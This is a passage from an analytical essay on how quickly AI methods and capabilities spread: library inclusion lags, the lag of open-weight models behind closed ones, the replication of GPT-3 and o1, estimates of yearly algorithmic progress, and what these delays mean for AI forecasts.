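Much of the disagreement is about which of the insurer's problems a better agent would solve. It would solve unreliability. If a claim takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it handles only 36 per cent of claims without a mistake, assuming that mistakes are independent and nobody catches them. At 99.5 per cent per step, it handles 90 per cent. A more capable agent could also match up the customer numbers in the three old systems. Greater capability would not change who is liable for a wrong refusal, and only the insurer or its regulator can decide that two clerks no longer have to approve everything.

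First use has spread quickly among individuals and developers and fairly quickly among large firms, so the critics look right about that so far. Narayanan and Kapoor look right about the results, since the share of respondents reporting any effect on profit hardly changed during a year in which agents spread through large firms. Three years of surveys can't confirm that the rest will take decades.

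McKinsey's next surveys could help show whether AI agents are drop-in workers that firms can use without redesigning their work. If they are, firms that have not redesigned their work should begin to report profits from AI about as often as firms that have. If redesign is the bottleneck, the gap between the two groups should persist even as agents improve.

### Comparing like with like

It would be easy to set the 30-day median inclusion lag of reinforcement-learning methods beside these surveys and conclude that software is a hundred times as fast as business. The figures measure different things:

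| Source | What spreads | What counts as arrival | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan | One training method | Code in a framework's main branch | 30 days, median of the methods included |
| Daniotti and colleagues | AI coding tools | AI wrote the function | 29% of US Python functions, end of 2024 |
| U.S. Census Bureau | AI of any kind | The firm used it in the past two weeks | 22% of US firms, July 2026 |
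| Tinkoff and colleagues | AI agents | Scaling in at least one function | 40% of large organizations, mid-2026 |
| Comin and Hobijn | One major technology | A country starts to use it | 45 years on average |

The 30-day figure for libraries is the time until a method becomes available. By that measure, business was no slower than the libraries, since a firm could open a ChatGPT account on the day of its release in November 2022.

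The gap between researchers and firms also narrows when both are measured by use. About three and a half years after the paper on Adam, 53 per cent of that year's studies applying deep learning to EEG reported using it. About as long after the release of ChatGPT, 22 per cent of American firms were using AI. This comparison still exaggerates the gap, because everyone in the EEG review was already training neural networks, while the Census Bureau's sample includes plumbers and restaurants. If the review had covered all neuroscientists, Adam's share would have been far lower. On the other hand, the 22 per cent includes kinds of AI much older than ChatGPT, and a firm counts if it used AI once in two weeks.

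A firm also doesn't have to adopt methods one at a time. When its chatbot supplier trains a new model with a better optimizer and switches customers over, the firm gets any benefit the same day, even if none of its employees have heard of the optimizer.

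## Comparisons between models, and methods that are never published

A chatbot company may never reveal which optimizer it used, and libraries can include only public methods. The delay between preprint and pull request can't be measured for an unpublished method, because neither exists.

When developers don't publish their methods, researchers compare models instead. They measure how long other developers take to match the leading model. They usually track developers of open-weight models, because outsiders can download and test these models. If a rival catches up in four months, it has by then copied the leader's unpublished methods, rediscovered them or found a way to do without them.

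### Reading a lag off an index

Developers eventually reach nearly full marks on any one benchmark, so researchers combine many into an index. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a technique from exam scoring that estimates each model's capability and each task's difficulty together:

odds of success = e^(capability − difficulty)

CAISI scales its index so that every 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. In May 2026 it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, 800. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time (odds of about 12.5 to 1).

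*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses release dates to convert such scores into a lag, counting from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open one. On an index from the company Artificial Analysis, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. The best closed model by then scored 60, and the 3.4 months don't include the time an open model will need to reach that score.

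Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organization, calculate the lag for every day rather than only for release days. In their data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. On those scores, Kimi K2.6 was at least 153 days behind when it was released. If no better open model appeared by 28 May, when the analysis ended, the lag would have grown to 191 days.

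The published estimate uses a more lenient rule, because the scores are uncertain. Edwards and Emberson repeatedly drew random samples of the benchmark results and recalculated the index. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the samples. By this rule, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

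Four months is probably an underestimate. The lag rises to six months if the open model's score has to be strictly higher. The lenient rule also makes the lag look shorter when the data are noisier, because a model with a very uncertain score can more easily win 5 per cent of the samples. The gap in points also fits the longer figure better. Open models were 8 points behind on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

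### How the lag depends on the test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for hacking skills in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short tasks and simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

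AISI warns against generalizing from these results to other capabilities. It also doesn't take the narrower gap as a sign that open models will soon match the large jump in cyber skills that two closed models made in April 2026. A later estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind in October.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the choice of benchmarks can matter. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 looked about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. On the benchmarks that CAISI selected, it was close to GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's technical paper puts V4 three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On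 PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 scored 44 and Opus 4.6 scored 60.

Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, for example by training on similar questions, which may do little for its other abilities. *How far behind are open models?* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private benchmarks can exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose mistakes can make a model perform worse. CAISI guarded against this by running DeepSeek's V4 itself and reproducing the company's published score on GPQA-Diamond.

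#### Models on a gaming computer

Many open-weight models are too large to run outside a data centre. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on a single top gaming graphics card matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

The card's memory limits the size of the model. An Nvidia RTX 5090 has about 29.8 gibibytes. A model with 40 billion parameters, stored at roughly 4 bits each, takes up 20.1 gibibytes. Working memory for 8,000 tokens of text takes another 6.6 gibibytes and other software about 2, which nearly fills the card. Reasoning models can generate 20,000 tokens for one answer, which raises the working memory to about 15 gibibytes. That would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters, so someone who wants long chains of reasoning may be further behind than the estimate suggests.

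Epoch drew trend lines through the best scores of small open models and of all models, and averaged the number of months between them. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 7.4 on GPQA-Diamond, but 12.4 on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The lag may be longer on LM Arena because developers tuned small models for the standard benchmarks. However, the small models were improving faster there, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80 for the leading models.

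### The replication of GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier traced how other developers came to have similar models. Meta completed the first successful replication, OPT-175B, 23 months after OpenAI described GPT-3. On 14 benchmarks, OPT-175B was on average about 2 per cent less accurate than GPT-3, just close enough to meet Cottier's standard for an equally good model.

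OpenAI had published GPT-3's design, training process and settings. It had not released the training code, the full dataset or the trained model, so Meta had to rebuild the code and collect its own data. Cottier's best guess is that the lack of public code delayed Meta by only two weeks, and EleutherAI, an independent group with less money and staff, by about two months on a smaller model. He also estimates that knowing all the settings reduces the computing a replication needs by about 8 per cent.

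These delays add up to a small part of the 23 months. Cottier found that the main obstacles were the cost of computing and the difficulty of hiring people who had trained models of that size. The costs below are his estimates, and the counts of arithmetic operations are from Epoch AI:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in the final training run | 3.1 × 10²³ | 4.3 × 10²³ |
| Cost of computing for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
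| Cost of computing, including trials | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta's final run used about 40 per cent more computation than OpenAI's but cost about a seventh as much, partly because Meta had newer chips. Part of the lag was therefore the time it took for such a run to become affordable.

DeepMind was much faster. It already had the computing power, the data and the engineers, and according to Cottier it lacked only the insight that such a large model would be so useful. The GPT-3 paper supplied that insight. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the paper, but didn't publish it until December 2021, so a measurement based on public releases would have put the lag at 19 months.

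The 23 months may also be too short. Cottier later wrote, in a discussion with a critic about whether OPT-175B was a successful replication, that he had missed some important evidence. He was 90 per cent confident that no model qualified by mid-November 2022, more than 29 months after the GPT-3 paper, if it had to be clearly better than GPT-3 and available for anyone to download.

### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

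OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 about four months later, in January 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, although it had not fully caught up. In the same comparison, which uses a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4.

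OpenAI revealed much less about o1 than it had about GPT-3. It announced that o1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and that the model's answers improved with more of this training and with more time to think. It published a few sample chains of reasoning, but not the algorithm, the training problems or the amount of computing, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Competitors knew that the approach worked and roughly what kind of training it involved, but not how to do it.

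DeepSeek had to work out how to train a model to reason. It already had GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same problem, which its researchers had published seven months before o1-preview. They found that simple automatic checks of the final answer could be enough if the model was strong to begin with. Their paper also reports that two more complicated approaches, scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible continuations, didn't work for them.

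Most of the computing for R1 had also been done already. R1 starts from DeepSeek-V3, a general model that DeepSeek released in December 2024. By Epoch AI's estimates, training V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than ten times as many as GPT-3, and the total for an updated R1 from May 2025 was 4.0 × 10²⁴. The extra training for reasoning therefore added only about a fifth to V3's total. A developer without such a model would have had to build one first, which would have taken far longer than four months.

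Alibaba's Qwen team, like DeepSeek, was close behind OpenAI. It released a preview of QwQ-32B, a small open reasoning model, on 28 November 2024, 77 days after o1-preview. In Epoch AI's data, the preview scored 56 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 60 per cent for o1-mini, a smaller model OpenAI released alongside o1-preview.

### Why a capability gap is not an algorithmic lag

Suppose an open-weight developer knows every method the leader uses but has only a quarter of the computing power. If it doubles its computing power every six months, it will be a year before it can train a model as good as the leader's current one. An observer would measure a 12-month lag, all of it due to the difference in computing power.

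A developer can also have better methods than a competitor whose model scores higher. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released less than six months later, took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, only 1.8 points below GPT-5. Its developer, Moonshot AI, may by then have had better methods than OpenAI used for GPT-5. This is far from certain, because Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and better data or training on a stronger model's answers could also explain the result.

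Training on another model's answers, called distillation, lets a developer gain some of that model's abilities without learning how its makers produced them. DeepSeek did this openly when it trained Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model on answers from R1. The resulting model, which did not go through R1's reinforcement learning, scored 62 per cent on GPQA-Diamond in Epoch AI's data, compared with 47 per cent for Qwen's own version from four months earlier.

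Distillation may work less well for some skills than for others, which would make the lag uneven. The Decoder suggests this as a possible reason why Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, trails the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws. This could happen if closed models refuse many requests for exploits, leaving rivals few good answers to copy.

Even after the methods have spread, one model can stay ahead of another because its developer has better data. A company with millions of users can learn from their requests, and it can pay experts to write problems and check answers. A rival that reads about the training method in a paper still lacks those examples. A measured lag of four months between models could therefore occur if the methods spread in a week, or if they never spread and rivals compensated in other ways.

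### Whether secrecy has lengthened the gap

Cottier estimated for Rethink Priorities that OpenAI delayed publishing the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine, in both cases partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. He was 70 per cent confident that the leading developers would become more secretive.

AI developers now often withhold even basic facts about their models. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training method, data and computing. Epoch AI has a confident estimate of the computing used to train GPT-3 but none for o1. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back strategic papers on generative AI for six months.

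The time rivals took to catch up shrank from 23 months for GPT-3 to more than a year for GPT-4 and about four months for o1-preview. It should have grown if secrecy were the main thing holding them back. But these are only three famous cases, and much else changed over those years. Many more companies had the money and staff to compete in 2024 than in 2020, and they had stronger models to start from.

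Recent measurements differ on whether the gap is widening or narrowing. Epoch's average rose from three months to four, but the gap in points rose only from 7 to 8, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11 around the newer figure, so there may have been no change. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills had narrowed since 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* had already reported that the general gap narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months. These findings don't show that secrecy has lengthened the gap, but they can't rule out that it kept the gap from shrinking further, because nobody can observe how quickly rivals would have caught up if the leaders had published everything.

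The events around R1 are some evidence that publishing a method helps it spread. OpenAI kept the method behind o1-preview secret, and in the four months between that model and R1, the only open reasoning model among the small models in Epoch AI's data was QwQ-32B-Preview. With R1, DeepSeek published both its recipe and a model whose answers others could copy. In the next four months, Microsoft, LG, Nous Research and a group led by Stanford all released small open reasoning models, and Qwen released several. Some of these projects must have been under way already, since the Stanford group's model came out within two weeks of R1, and others may have been responding to o1.

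The measured lag is also too short when laboratories delay releasing finished models. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and an open model matches it in September. The lag measured from the public release is four months, but the laboratory had the capability, and the methods behind it, eight months before the open model matched it. Edwards and Emberson give unreleased models as one reason their estimate may be too low. If laboratories start to hold models back for longer, the measured lag could stay at four months while the real one grows. Outsiders could check this if laboratories recorded when they first used each important method and published the dates a few years later.

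## What the delays imply for forecasts

Most forecasts of AI progress concern the best models and methods that exist on a given date, but most people use older ones. A year's delay puts a user far behind if methods improve tenfold in that year, but makes almost no difference if they barely change.

### The cost of being behind

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by the fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance, apart from better chips. Let *G* be the yearly factor. If *G* is 3, a result that takes 900 units of computing with today's methods will take 300 with next year's. Somebody who is still using today's methods a year from now will need three times as much computing as an up-to-date rival. For a user who is *L* years behind,

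computing needed ÷ computing an up-to-date user needs = G^L

The columns below use three published estimates of *G*.

| Time behind | *G* = 3 | *G* = 6 | *G* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.41 |
| Six months | 1.73 | 2.45 | 7.75 |
| One year | 3 | 6 | 60 |

A month's delay therefore raises the computing needed by between 10 and 41 per cent. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) cite an estimate in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the computing power a dollar buys in graphics chips doubles about every two years, or grows by a factor of 1.41 a year. At the highest value of *G*, being a month behind on methods adds about as much to the cost as being a year behind on chips.

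The formula assumes the user is behind on every algorithmic advance. PyTorch users who waited 12 months for Muon lost only Muon's own advantage, so they did not need three times as much computing. Estimates of that advantage for larger models range from almost nothing to a factor of two. The formula also can't be used to convert the 30-day median for reinforcement-learning methods into a 10 per cent increase in computing, because that median leaves out the methods that were never added.

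### Why estimates of *G* run from 3 to 60

The lowest of the three estimates comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted an equation to results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In the equation, a model predicts text better if it has more parameters, more training text or a later publication date, which stands in for better methods. The study found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes *G* roughly 3. The 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to *G* values from about 5.3 down to 1.8. The study covers only pre-training, the stage before reinforcement learning.

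Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score and related it to computing:

capability = *k* × log(computing) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability increases with extra computing, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated *k* at 0.168 from families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at several sizes. They found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so *G* is e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

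*k* is the weak point because only three model families had enough data to estimate it, all of them Meta's Llama models, with four models per family. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a *G* of 4, while using only Llama 3.1 gives 20. If extra computing adds little capability, better methods have to explain more of the improvement, so a small error in *k* changes *G* a great deal. Across the three families, plausible values of *G* range from 1 to 50.

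The highest figure is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For a given score on the Artificial Analysis index, it finds the model that reached that score with the least computing at each date, then draws a line through those models. Across different scores, with models from March 2023 to September 2025, the median is 16× per year and the weighted average is about 60×.

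These lines often rest on very few models. MIRI's full post gives rates from 2 a year at a score of 50 to 30,000 a year at a score of 45. At 45, the line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of computing. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same range but used far less computing. The post's author notes that methods did not advance tenfold that week. Removing Grok 3 still leaves a rate of about 3,000 a year. The author's overall estimate, which also draws on other studies, is 20 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

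#### Catching up and leading

Much of the gap between 3 and 60 arises because the estimates measure different things. MIRI's figure describes how fast it becomes cheaper to match what another developer has already done. A follower can train on the leader's answers, knows that the goal is achievable, and may only have to beat an inefficient first attempt. The two studies led by Ho are meant to measure how much the leaders themselves gain from better methods, and Ho, Denain and colleagues exclude models they know to be distilled.

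MIRI's data also cover a different period, which includes the arrival of reasoning models. One commenter on the post argued that these models look cheaper than they are because they use more computation per answer, and that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks.

Even with perfect data, the choice of target can change how much newer methods seem to have contributed. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains this for image recognition. Early methods can reach an easy target with a little more computing, so newer methods seem to have contributed little. But early methods might never reach a hard target with any realistic amount of computing, which makes newer methods seem to have contributed nearly everything.

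The MIRI post also includes a forecast that others can check. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations of training. The post predicted that a year later, the model needing the least training compute to score 65 would use 1.9 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth as many. The critic had called the method unreliable but made a similar prediction of 3 × 10²³, about a thirteenth as many. Checking either forecast requires the 2025 version of the index, because even much newer models score lower on the current one.

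#### Better data

Forecasters usually treat everything that more computing can't explain as algorithmic progress. Beren argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that this term is misleading because most of the remainder comes from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by separating changes in models from changes in data. The models ranged from GPT-2's design to OLMo-2's, with newer optimizers and other parts. The data ranged from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered with a trained classifier. Taken at face value, the results show that most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from data, but Patel and Han caution against that reading.

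If data did contribute most of the gain, delays in libraries matter less than the table suggests. Someone training on UltraFineWeb, which anyone can download, may be nearly up to date even with an old version of PyTorch, while someone training on a 2019 collection of text would still be years behind with the newest version.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and arrives at a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, for all improvements in training, including data. That figure is reasonable for forecasting what developers can do overall. For delays in libraries, a factor of 3 or less is better, because a library supplies neither the data nor a stronger model's answers. At that rate, a month's delay means missing an efficiency gain of at most about 10 per cent.

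Agreement between studies on a figure of 3 should not add much confidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources with halving times between six and eight months and argues that they measure different things. The sources are a study of text prediction by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate based on the falling price of running open models.

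### Lags that stay constant, shrink or grow

If the best methods improve exponentially at a rate *g*, their efficiency at time *t* is e^(gt), where *g* is the natural logarithm of *G*. A follower who is *L* years behind has the efficiency that the leader had *L* years ago:

follower's efficiency = e^(g(t − L)) = e^(−gL) × e^(gt)

If the lag *L* is constant, e^(−gL) is a fixed number, so the follower's curve is the leader's shifted *L* years later, and both grow at the same rate. If *G* is 3, someone who is always six months behind still sees methods improve threefold every year.

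A forecaster can easily count the same delay twice. A trend fitted to the models that ordinary users ran in past years already includes the time new methods took to reach those users. Extending that trend and then adding six months for slow adoption would make the forecast six months too late.

If the lag changes over time, the follower's growth rate becomes

*g* × (1 − d*L*/d*t*)

where d*L*/d*t* is the change in the lag per year. Suppose the lag shrinks steadily from 12 months to 6 over two years, so that d*L*/d*t* is −0.25. With *G* at 3, the follower's efficiency grows by a factor of 3^1.25, or 3.9, in each of those years. Once the lag stops shrinking, growth returns to 3 a year. The follower keeps a one-time gain of 3^0.5, or 1.73. If the lag instead grew by three months a year, the follower would improve by a factor of only 2.3 a year, and if it grew by a full year every year, the follower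 would not improve at all.

The gain from shortening a delay is limited because the delay can't fall below zero. Eliminating a one-month delay gives a user a one-time speedup of 10 per cent. A forecaster who expects AI coding tools to bring methods into libraries sooner should add that one-time gain to the curve without changing its slope.

#### Delays within research

The slope can change if the delay slows the research that produces new methods. Suppose each round of research takes six months, including one month in which researchers wait for the previous round's methods to reach their library. Removing the wait raises the number of rounds from 2 to 2.4 a year. If each round brings the same proportional improvement, *G* rises from 3 to 3^1.2, or about 3.7, and stays at that level.

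Developers of large models mostly avoid waiting for public libraries to adopt a new method by changing their own software, so this delay probably has little effect today. Its effect could grow if AI speeds up the rest of the work. For example, if a round of development takes six months, including one month of waiting, and AI cuts the other five months to one, waiting would take up half of the round. The important delay would then be the time a method takes to spread between teams within a company, which public repositories don't record.

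### A chain of delays from paper to business

In a hypothetical example, a new method takes 30 days to reach a library. A firm that could use it upgrades six months later, then spends two years building a product, training staff and changing its procedures.

| Step | Days | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Into a library | 30 | 3% |
| Upgrade | 183 | 19% |
| Business use | 730 | 77% |
| Total | 943 | 100% (rounded) |

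Adding the method to the library on the day of publication would save about 3 per cent of the time. Shortening the last step by a tenth would save 73 days, more than twice as much. This arithmetic underlies the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* that faster invention does little to speed up the changes firms have to make.

The saving could be even smaller than 3 per cent, because the steps may overlap. If the firm prepares its data and staff during the first seven months, the method will be available well before the firm can use it, and faster inclusion saves nothing. The saving could also be larger, because the same preparation may serve many methods. A firm that has already spent two years setting up an AI product can install the next optimizer with an ordinary upgrade, which takes 213 days from publication in this example. Removing the library delay would then save 14 per cent.

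The length of the chain therefore depends on whether the forecast concerns a firm's first use of AI or its later improvements. A forecast that applies the full two and a half years to every new method would place improvements in AI products far too late. Firms that rent a model from a supplier may skip the first two steps.

### When a few methods bring most of the gain

An inclusion rate is a poor guide to progress if a few methods bring most of the gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this for language models by training small transformers with one modern component removed at a time and measuring how much more computing each needed to reach the same loss. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer,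 predicted a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency. The combined changes gave only a 7.9-fold improvement, so the gains partly overlap.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing, from a factor of 7.9 at one level of loss to 29 at a lower level. Extended to the training budgets of 2023, the advantage reaches 352 for an early version of the transformer. A further factor of 3.7 comes from the "Chinchilla" rule, which says how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. The total for all the advances, relative to an LSTM, is about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms:

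log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360) ≈ 88%

Two advances therefore account for most of the estimated progress. If we treat the gains as separable, which is only roughly true, a user in 2023 with only those two advances would have needed about 2.6 times as much computing as a user with all of them. A user with everything except the transformer would have needed about 350 times as much, even though a count of methods would rank that user far ahead of the first.

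The falling inclusion rate in reinforcement learning therefore slows users down only if the omitted methods would have helped them much. But permanent omissions are worse than delays because they lower the growth rate. If users of a library never received 12 per cent of each year's gain, measured on a log scale, a *G* of 3 would become 3^0.88, or 2.6, and they would fall a further 14 per cent behind every year.

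The advances that raise *G* also don't always need a library. The Chinchilla rule, for example, is a calculation that anyone who had read the paper could apply the same day. FlashAttention did need expert code, but Gundlach and colleagues note that it saves time without reducing the number of operations, so a measure based on that number does not capture its benefit.

#### Small users and old baselines

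If the largest gains appear only in large training runs, small users lose less by being behind. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better methods may have brought only about a 20-fold gain. By the usual rule of thumb, chips improved 32-fold in a decade. Using *G* = 3 for a hobbyist's small model would therefore overstate the loss from using an old library.

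Methods whose benefits grow with scale are also hard to recognize in small tests. Framework maintainers therefore have good reason to prefer methods with results from large models, as they seem to do. A method that helps only at scale could also look useless to everyone who can't afford a large run.

*G* also depends on the choice of baseline. A mixture-of-experts transformer needs about half as much computing as an ordinary one at any scale. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to gain 63 per cent in efficiency every year when measured against an LSTM, though the design never changes and its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. A user whose library is a year old needs to know how this year's methods compare with last year's, but a *G* measured against the methods of 2012 can be high even if nobody has invented anything useful in the past year.

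These results depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling tests had about 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extends the LSTM results across roughly five orders of magnitude of computing. Better-tuned LSTMs could narrow the gap with transformers. The study also stops at 2023 and includes no experiments on changes in training data. The exact figure of 88 per cent therefore deserves little weight, but the finding that gains are very unequal fits the comparisons of optimizers and reinforcement-learning methods.

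### Wider access while the leaders move ahead

Pilz and colleagues model how falling training costs affect developers with different budgets. A developer's spending and the price of chips determine how many operations it can run, and the quality of its methods determines how well the resulting system performs. As chips and methods improve, a given performance costs less to reach, which they call the access effect, and a given budget buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. More people could then afford to train that classifier, and anyone with $1,000 could train a better one.

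Suppose a large developer spends $100 million on a training run and a small company can spend $1 million. If *G* is 3 and chips improve by a factor of 1.41 a year, a dollar goes 4.2 times as far each year. The small company can match the large developer's original result after

log(100) ÷ log(4.2) ≈ 3.2 years

By then, if both budgets are unchanged, the large developer can again afford a run with 100 times as much effective computing as the small company's, so the gap between them is the same even though the capability has spread.

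Suppose the small company receives every new method a month late. It catches up with the original result only about three weeks later than before, because chips keep getting cheaper while it waits. If it receives no new methods and relies on cheaper chips alone, catching up takes about 13 years. A forecast of who will have a capability therefore depends heavily on whether methods spread, and very little on whether they take a few days or a few weeks to do so.

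The first version of Pilz and colleagues' model assumes that everyone gets better methods at the same time. They later relax that assumption because the largest developers can hire the researchers most likely to make advances and have become reluctant to publish them. Secret advances spread only through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs. The largest developers have also increased their spending faster than everyone else, which widens their lead further.

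Other changes can close the gap between a large developer and a small company. If the large developer releases an open-weight model, the small company doesn't have to train its own. The gap can also close when performance nears the limit of what is useful. Programs that recognize handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost nothing left to gain and others could catch up.

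Pilz and colleagues focus mainly on dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws to exploit. The largest developers are likely to discover these capabilities first, which gives others a chance to prepare defences before more developers catch up. In the example, slow libraries add three weeks to a period of more than three years, so a government could not rely on them for more time to prepare.

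### What forecasting models assume

Forecasting models usually represent algorithmic progress as growth in "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, for example, starts from a rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 2.5, which researchers had estimated for computer vision. Users can scale this rate in case progress towards transformative AI differs from progress in image recognition. According to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, Tom Davidson included a similar idea in his 2023 economic model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating some work to automating nearly all of it.

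It is clearly unrealistic to assume that all developers are equally efficient. Epoch AI's review says that one of its author's own studies makes this false assumption, and reports an argument that correcting it could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times lower. The records of the reinforcement-learning frameworks are also evidence against the assumption, since most of the recent methods they include are in only one framework. The assumption matters little in a forecast of when somebody will first train a model with a certain capability, because the developers most likely to do so don't wait for libraries. It matters more if a forecaster uses the same curve to predict when a university or a small company could do it.

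Assuming a constant lag is easier to defend. Pan's data show no clear change in how quickly reinforcement-learning methods reach their first framework, and Epoch AI measured a change of only about a month in the lag of open-weight models. Both records are short, so they support the assumption only for a year or two ahead, and they provide little evidence about a period in which AI does most of the programming and review.

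Gundlach and colleagues object to another common assumption, that efficiency grows smoothly at every level of computing power. They attribute this assumption to the scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, and to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. If the largest gains depend on scale, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of computing power. A forecast that treats the two as independent would then be too optimistic. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence makes the assumption doubtful but doesn't refute it, because they extrapolate far and much of the progress may come from data.

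The issue is most important for forecasts in which AI research speeds itself up. These forecasts depend on how much efficiency rises when total research effort doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, progress accelerates without any additional computing, and if it less than doubles, the acceleration fades. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Epoch AI's review identifies two errors in these estimates. Several assume a *G* of 3, which is probably too low for training as a whole and makes research look less productive than it is. They also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, which makes research look more productive than it is. The review leans against a runaway acceleration but doesn't rule it out. Delays in public libraries can't settle this question, since the research would take place inside companies with their own software.

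*GATE* goes beyond forecasting capabilities by linking AI development to automation, investment and economic growth. It includes adjustment costs, the extra expense of changing something quickly. Surveys of firms support including some friction, because large organizations have adopted AI agents much faster than they have reported profits from AI. But the surveys don't show how large the friction should be, because they count firms that use AI and seldom record how long each firm spent on data, staff or legal approval. A cost that falls as a firm spends more also can't represent a delay such as a regulator taking a year to decide.

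For most of these forecasts, uncertainty about the annual gain, *G*, matters far more than the library lag. Epoch AI's interval for *G* runs from 2 to 50, which implies a total gain over three years of between 8-fold and 125,000-fold. Removing a one-month delay would raise that total by 6 per cent if *G* is 2 and by 39 per cent if it is 50. Forecasters would learn more from repeating the experiments on methods and data at larger scale than from measuring inclusion lags to the nearest day.
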